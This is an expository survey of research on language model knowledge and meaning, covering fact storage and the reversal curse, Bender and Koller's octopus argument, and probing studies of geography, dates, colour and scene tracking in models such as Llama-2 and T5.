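The two figures measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the second as a refinement of the first. Morris and colleagues count everything a model retains about an exact sequence of tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, not what the model stores about the sentences that express them. The lower figure therefore better indicates how many facts a model can hold, and the higher one how much of its training text it could memorise word for word. Morris and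 colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until they reach capacity, then retain less about each passage as they learn patterns that many passages share.

### The reversal curse

A language model that can recall a fact when given its subject may fail to recall it when given its object. Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail when asked what B is, which they called the reversal curse. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that can identify the Boardwalk club as the place where Oasis played their first gig, but can't identify which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

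The usual explanation is the direction of training. If the text mentions Oasis first, next-word prediction practises

P(Boardwalk | Oasis, first gig) and not P(Oasis | Boardwalk, first gig)

Training a network to predict B from A need not change its prediction of A from B, whereas a single database entry can answer both questions. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified model that stores its associations in a single matrix. After training in one direction only, the part of the matrix that would link B back to A is still zero, so the model does not score the right answer above a wrong one. Researchers have also attributed the problem to the training data, which may state many facts in one order far more often than in the other.

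Most of the proposed remedies train the model to predict in the missing direction. Some researchers train on reversed text, and others change the architecture or hide tokens anywhere in the sentence, as BERT's training does. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two kinds of masked training on four tests of reversal. Both helped, but only when training required the model to predict the entity that answers the reverse question; reading in both directions was not enough. Probes also suggest that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. Masked training seems to teach a model the same fact twice, once in each direction, just as varied biographies teach it to predict an employer from different starting points.

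### Rare and reversed facts in models of 2025 and 2026

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. A model has stored a fact if it usually gives the right answer after reading the original article up to the point where the fact appears. It counts as knowing the fact if it usually answers four questions correctly without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed.

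GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning. When they could reason before answering, that share fell to 11% or 12%. Smaller models often had not stored the facts at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, and the 27-billion-parameter version had failed to store 23%.

Gemini 3 Pro had more trouble recalling rare facts than storing them. It had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of Wikipedia pages, compared with 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. Reasoning reduced this gap from 21 points to 12.5.

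These results make Kandpal and colleagues' estimate of 10¹⁸ parameters look too pessimistic, though the two studies define rarity differently. Developers are likely to include even obscure Wikipedia pages in pretraining, and may repeat them. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) looks for harder facts in the web text that developers' filters discard, where different sources may also give different accounts. The test for storage may also count somewhat too many facts as stored, because it supplies over a hundred words of the article on average, which could help a model guess. Calderon and colleagues did try to exclude facts that the passage gives away.

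The reversal curse is milder in these models but has not disappeared. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74% when it was reversed. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so a model can often pick out the answer to a reversed question even when it cannot produce it unaided. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from 9 points to 2. Calderon and colleagues think that reasoning mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored, since it recovered far fewer of the facts that had failed the storage test. For reversed questions, a model might also generate several candidate answers and check each one in the direction it learned. The newest models tested were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, so the remaining gap may be smaller in models released later in 2026.

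## Whether text alone can teach meaning

A model can complete "Dante was born in ___" with *Florence* without anything connecting the word to the Italian city. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of text could supply that connection. They were objecting to claims that models such as BERT and GPT-2 understood language.

### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or the bytes of a file. Meaning, in their definition, is a relation M between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across:

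M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language. The intent behind "Open the window!", for example, concerns a particular window. A language model's training data contains expressions without their intents, so they conclude that the model cannot learn which intents go with which expressions. They argue that it also cannot learn conventional meaning, the meaning an expression keeps across contexts, because that too has to connect with the world.

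In their main illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus can only reply with something B has said in response to similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer. Its earlier replies had seemed meaningful because A interpreted them that way.

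The story supports two claims. The first, that the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, follows directly from the set-up. The second is a prediction about behaviour, that the octopus's replies must eventually expose it because people keep expressing new intents and no stock of memorised answers can cover them all. This prediction has held up poorly. GPT-2 answered the plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!", but a chatbot of 2026 gives sensible advice. The chatbot has had far more text than the octopus, as well as training after pretraining, but Bender and Koller hold that the quantity of text makes no difference.

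Bender and Koller's argument applies only to models trained purely on form. It doesn't cover training on captioned photographs, or on datasets like SNLI, whose labels state how two sentences are related. They also grant that BERT has probably learned "a potentially useful, but incomplete, reflection of the actual meaning".

### A formal version

Another of their examples is a model that is trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without inputs or outputs, and then has to run a program. Critics replied that public code contains unit tests, which state what code should return. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much a system could learn from such statements in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*.

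Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in the context κ. The learner can ask an oracle whether

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧

for any two expressions in any context. After a finite number of questions, it has to produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, must then use the representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in any given context.

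A learner can acquire meaning from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. "2+6" and "8" then get the same number.

Learning meaning from text alone can become impossible when the values of expressions depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages, each with its own hidden number m, whose programs print whether some number n is less than m. Suppose the learner has tried values of n up to 1,000 and the result was always *true*. The hidden number could be 1,001 or infinite. The learner's representations are the same in both cases, but the right answers differ at n = 1,001. However many values of n the learner tries, its representations will give a wrong answer for some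 m.

The proof depends on strict assumptions. The learner must be right in every context, however long. Values depend only on the surrounding text, not the state of the world, which rules out much of ordinary language. Merrill and colleagues prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect them to be harder. The proof also needs the hidden number n to have no upper limit, because if n can't exceed a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to find it. And a learner that could run the programs and read their output would get the same answers the oracle gives, so it would fail too. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the limits of finite data than of a special weakness of text.

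### Meaning as relations among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that a word gets its meaning from what it refers to. *Justice* has no visible referent and *perpetual motion machine* can't have one, yet both terms mean something. People used *morning star* and *evening star* before they knew that both refer to Venus.

Even *postage stamp* is hard to tie to an object. If a country issued stamps made of glass, or sold them entirely online, people would still recognise them as stamps, because they would still buy them to have letters delivered. According to conceptual role theory, the meaning of *stamp* lies mostly in its relations to *payment*, *letter* and *delivery*. Similarly, the equation f = m · a relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them separately, and most people who use it can say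 little about what mass physically is.

Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal relations between concepts because people's concepts shaped it. Similarly, astronomers could build a theory of gravity from the moon's movement because gravity produced that movement. Mathematicians have proved that the geometry of a complicated system can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of one changing quantity. These results don't establish that text is such a record, but they make it risky to rely on intuition about what a learner could infer from text.

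Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. They accept that the octopus lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like, but they think it has a partial concept, as people had of water before they knew it was H₂O.

Bender and Koller would count relations among expressions as more form. They cite Stevan Harnad's point that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), as summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models*, still treat reference as part of meaning but reply that it doesn't require personal contact with the thing referred to. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has a history of using his name. A model that learned from the community's writing might inherit the reference, but that depends on whether reading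 a community's text is enough to join it.

Part of this dispute is about how to define *meaning*. If meaning is a relation between text and speakers' intents, then text without those intents lacks one side of the relation by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) relates the argument to an older distinction between what an expression means in the language and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A reader could accept the argument for speaker meaning and reject it for expression meaning, although Bender and Koller apply it to both. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the NLP researchers thought that a model could gain a nontrivial understanding of language from text alone.

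Experiments can settle narrower questions, such as whether vectors learned from text are arranged like the things the words stand for, whether a model uses that arrangement, and how much outside information is needed to match the vectors to the world.

### Places and dates

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to map 50 large American cities using only the text of newspapers. They used latent semantic analysis, an older method that compresses counts of how often each word occurs in each paragraph into vectors of 300 numbers. They computed the cosine between the vectors of every two cities and placed the cities on a plane so that similar ones were close together. The two-dimensional correlation between the resulting map and the real one was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*.

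These maps are rough. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the text did not determine absolute locations and was equally consistent with the true map and one with north and south reversed. Relations alone can leave more than one way to match them to the world.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used far more names and larger models. They ran each name through Llama-2, took the vector of its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The table shows R² on names not used to train the probe. A score of 1 is perfect, and always guessing the average gives 0.

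| What the probe predicts | Number of names | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year a historical figure died | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
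| Date of a news headline | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

More flexible probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that tracked location or date across several kinds of name, and concluded that the models have basic ingredients of a world model.

They noted that a probe could score well even if the model only records which country a place is in, because the probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training labels. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's correct location than it put the place itself. For the largest model, the average error rose from 7% to 16%, where chance would give 50%. The probe tended to put the omitted countries in the right direction but not in the right position.

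Barenholtz (2026) pursued the objection in *World Properties without World Models* by giving static vectors the same task. The table covers names that also have a Wikipedia2Vec entity vector, which represents one place or person rather than the words in the name. The last column is the correlation between true and predicted latitude among places in the same country.

| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death | Order within countries |
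|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 0.36 |

Static vectors recover much of the geography, apparently from clues that have little to do with maps. For example, the vectors for places further east are closer to those for British spellings such as *organising*, and the vectors for places further west are closer to those for American universities. Predicting only the right country would give an R² of about 0.96, so a high score requires little information about where places lie within a country. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from every kind of vector were worse than guessing the average location.

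But R² understates the gap between the static vectors and the language models. The entity vectors match Pythia on R², yet their typical error is twice as large. They also have an advantage, because someone has already identified which *Springfield* or *Dante* is meant, while the language model has to infer this from the name.

Barenholtz's result weakens the claim that Llama-2 has built a map, since associations between words could produce most of the scores. But static vectors also come from text, so their success supports Piantadosi and Hill's claim that text carries traces of the world. In both studies, people supplied the link to real coordinates by training the probe on thousands of locations.

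A later method needs far fewer labels. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, subtracted the embeddings of late texts from those of early ones to get a direction for time, then ranked other texts along it. This put State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019 in roughly chronological order. But speeches discuss the events of their year, so the ranking may also reflect changing topics.

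### Colour

Colour is a harder case for text, because people learn it by looking. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) used 330 colour samples that 51 people had named. The researchers located each sample in CIELAB, a space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They then took vectors for the colour words from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

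Two tests compare the space of word vectors with the space of colours. The similarity test takes the 18 most common colour words and uses a rank correlation to measure how well the similarity of their vectors matches the similarity of the colours. The mapping test trains a linear map from word vectors to colours. Its score is the share of variance the map explains, minus the share it explains after the colours are shuffled.

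| Vectors | Similarity test | Mapping test |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts, window of three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| BERT, words in random sentences, best layer | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| BERT, words in identical sentences, best layer | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| ELECTRA, words in identical sentences, best layer | 0.23 | 0.78 |

Text holds some of the structure of colour vision, since shuffling the colours removed the correlation. Abdou and colleagues also conclude that large pretrained models capture this structure markedly better than simple statistics do, but the table only weakly supports this. In the similarity test on 18 words, BERT beats fastText by at most 0.03, and that lead depends on choosing BERT's best layer. BERT's average across layers is 0.20 or 0.19, below fastText's score.

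A correlation of about 0.25 is also far from showing that a model knows what red looks like. But a model may need only a few examples to connect its colour words to colours. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2021) in which language models given a few grounded examples could align their concepts with the real structure. If so, text can teach a model most of how words relate to one another, and a few grounded examples can establish what each word refers to.

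### Described scenes

Static vectors can't explain how a model keeps track of a changing situation, because they stay the same whatever happens in the text. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested for such tracking in T5 and BART, another pretrained encoder-decoder. One dataset, Alchemy, describes the contents of several beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other, TextWorld, comes from text games in which a player moves around rooms and handles objects.

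The team fine-tuned each model to predict the next piece of text, froze it, and trained a linear probe to recover the final state of each beaker or object. In Alchemy, the probe used only the vectors for the beaker's original description. Those words don't mention the later changes, so the model must have added that information to the vectors while processing the rest of the text. The table gives the percentage of final states for which the probe got every fact right.

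| Source of the answer | Alchemy, each beaker | Alchemy, whole scene | TextWorld, each object or pair | TextWorld, whole scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing changes | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Model without pretraining, fine-tuned | 62.8 | 1.5 | 81.2 | 14.4 |
| T5, pretrained only | 74.1 | 4.3 | 94.3 | 38.9 |
| T5, pretrained and fine-tuned | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |

Pretraining on ordinary text accounted for most of the gain on single beakers and objects, but the models were still poor at whole scenes that people would find very easy.

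Li and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this information. They took one text in which somebody empties the first beaker and another in which somebody empties the second, and copied the second beaker's vectors from the second text into the first. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but T5's next instructions fitted that situation 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% when it was given the two unaltered texts. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because changing the vectors changed what the model wrote.

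*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) reports similar evidence for larger models, whose vectors encode the positions of described objects. A sceptic can accept this evidence and still object that nothing in T5 connects the word *beaker* with a glass vessel. But the experiments do rule out the view that these models track only which words tend to occur together.

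### Agreement between models

If text and images both reflect the same world, models trained on text and models trained on images might represent things in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that they increasingly do. They tested whether captions that are close together in a language model's space belong to images that are close together in a vision model's space, and found more overlap for better language models. But the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement. Some of the overlap may also come from people's choices about what to photograph and what to mention in a caption.

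Text models can be similar enough that embeddings from one can be converted into another's space. Jha and colleagues did this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) without any matched pairs to learn from. Earlier work cited by Piantadosi and Hill had done the same for word vectors in different languages. These results are good evidence that the relations among vectors are regular enough to identify individual items, but weaker evidence that those relations match the world, because models trained on similar text could share its errors.

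Bender and Koller concluded that if a system learned to translate accurately from unpaired text in two languages, this would show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Under their definition of meaning, even perfect translation by such a system would not count as evidence against their argument.

### What people leave unwritten

Text is also a biased record of the world, because people seldom write what everyone knows, a tendency called reporting bias. Dogs nearly always have four legs, so writers rarely mention it, and Bender and Koller use *four-legged dogs* as an example of how the distribution of words can differ from the distribution of things. Colour words are affected too, and Abdou and colleagues found that their vectors matched perception less well when the words occurred mainly in fixed combinations.

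Ruder warned in The Gradient in 2018 that most common sense is hard to learn from text alone. BERT-large's poor performance on LAMA's common-sense statements was consistent with this. But GPT-3, also pretrained only on text, came within three points of the best fine-tuned model at choosing the likelier cause or effect of an everyday event. RoBERTa also got better at working out what a pronoun refers to when that requires common sense, but most of its progress took more than a billion words of pretraining text.

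Ruder described a real difficulty, that writers leave common-sense facts unstated, but training on much more text largely overcame it on tests of common sense. Unstated facts still have consequences that people write about. A writer may never mention that dogs have four legs, but will mention a dog that limps on three. These tests cover only common sense that people can put into a question, so they leave out much of what people know from handling objects.

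The strongest models of 2026 answer everyday questions well, but their developers train them on images, human feedback and the results of the models' own attempts as well as on text. Their performance therefore doesn't show how much meaning a model could learn from text alone.
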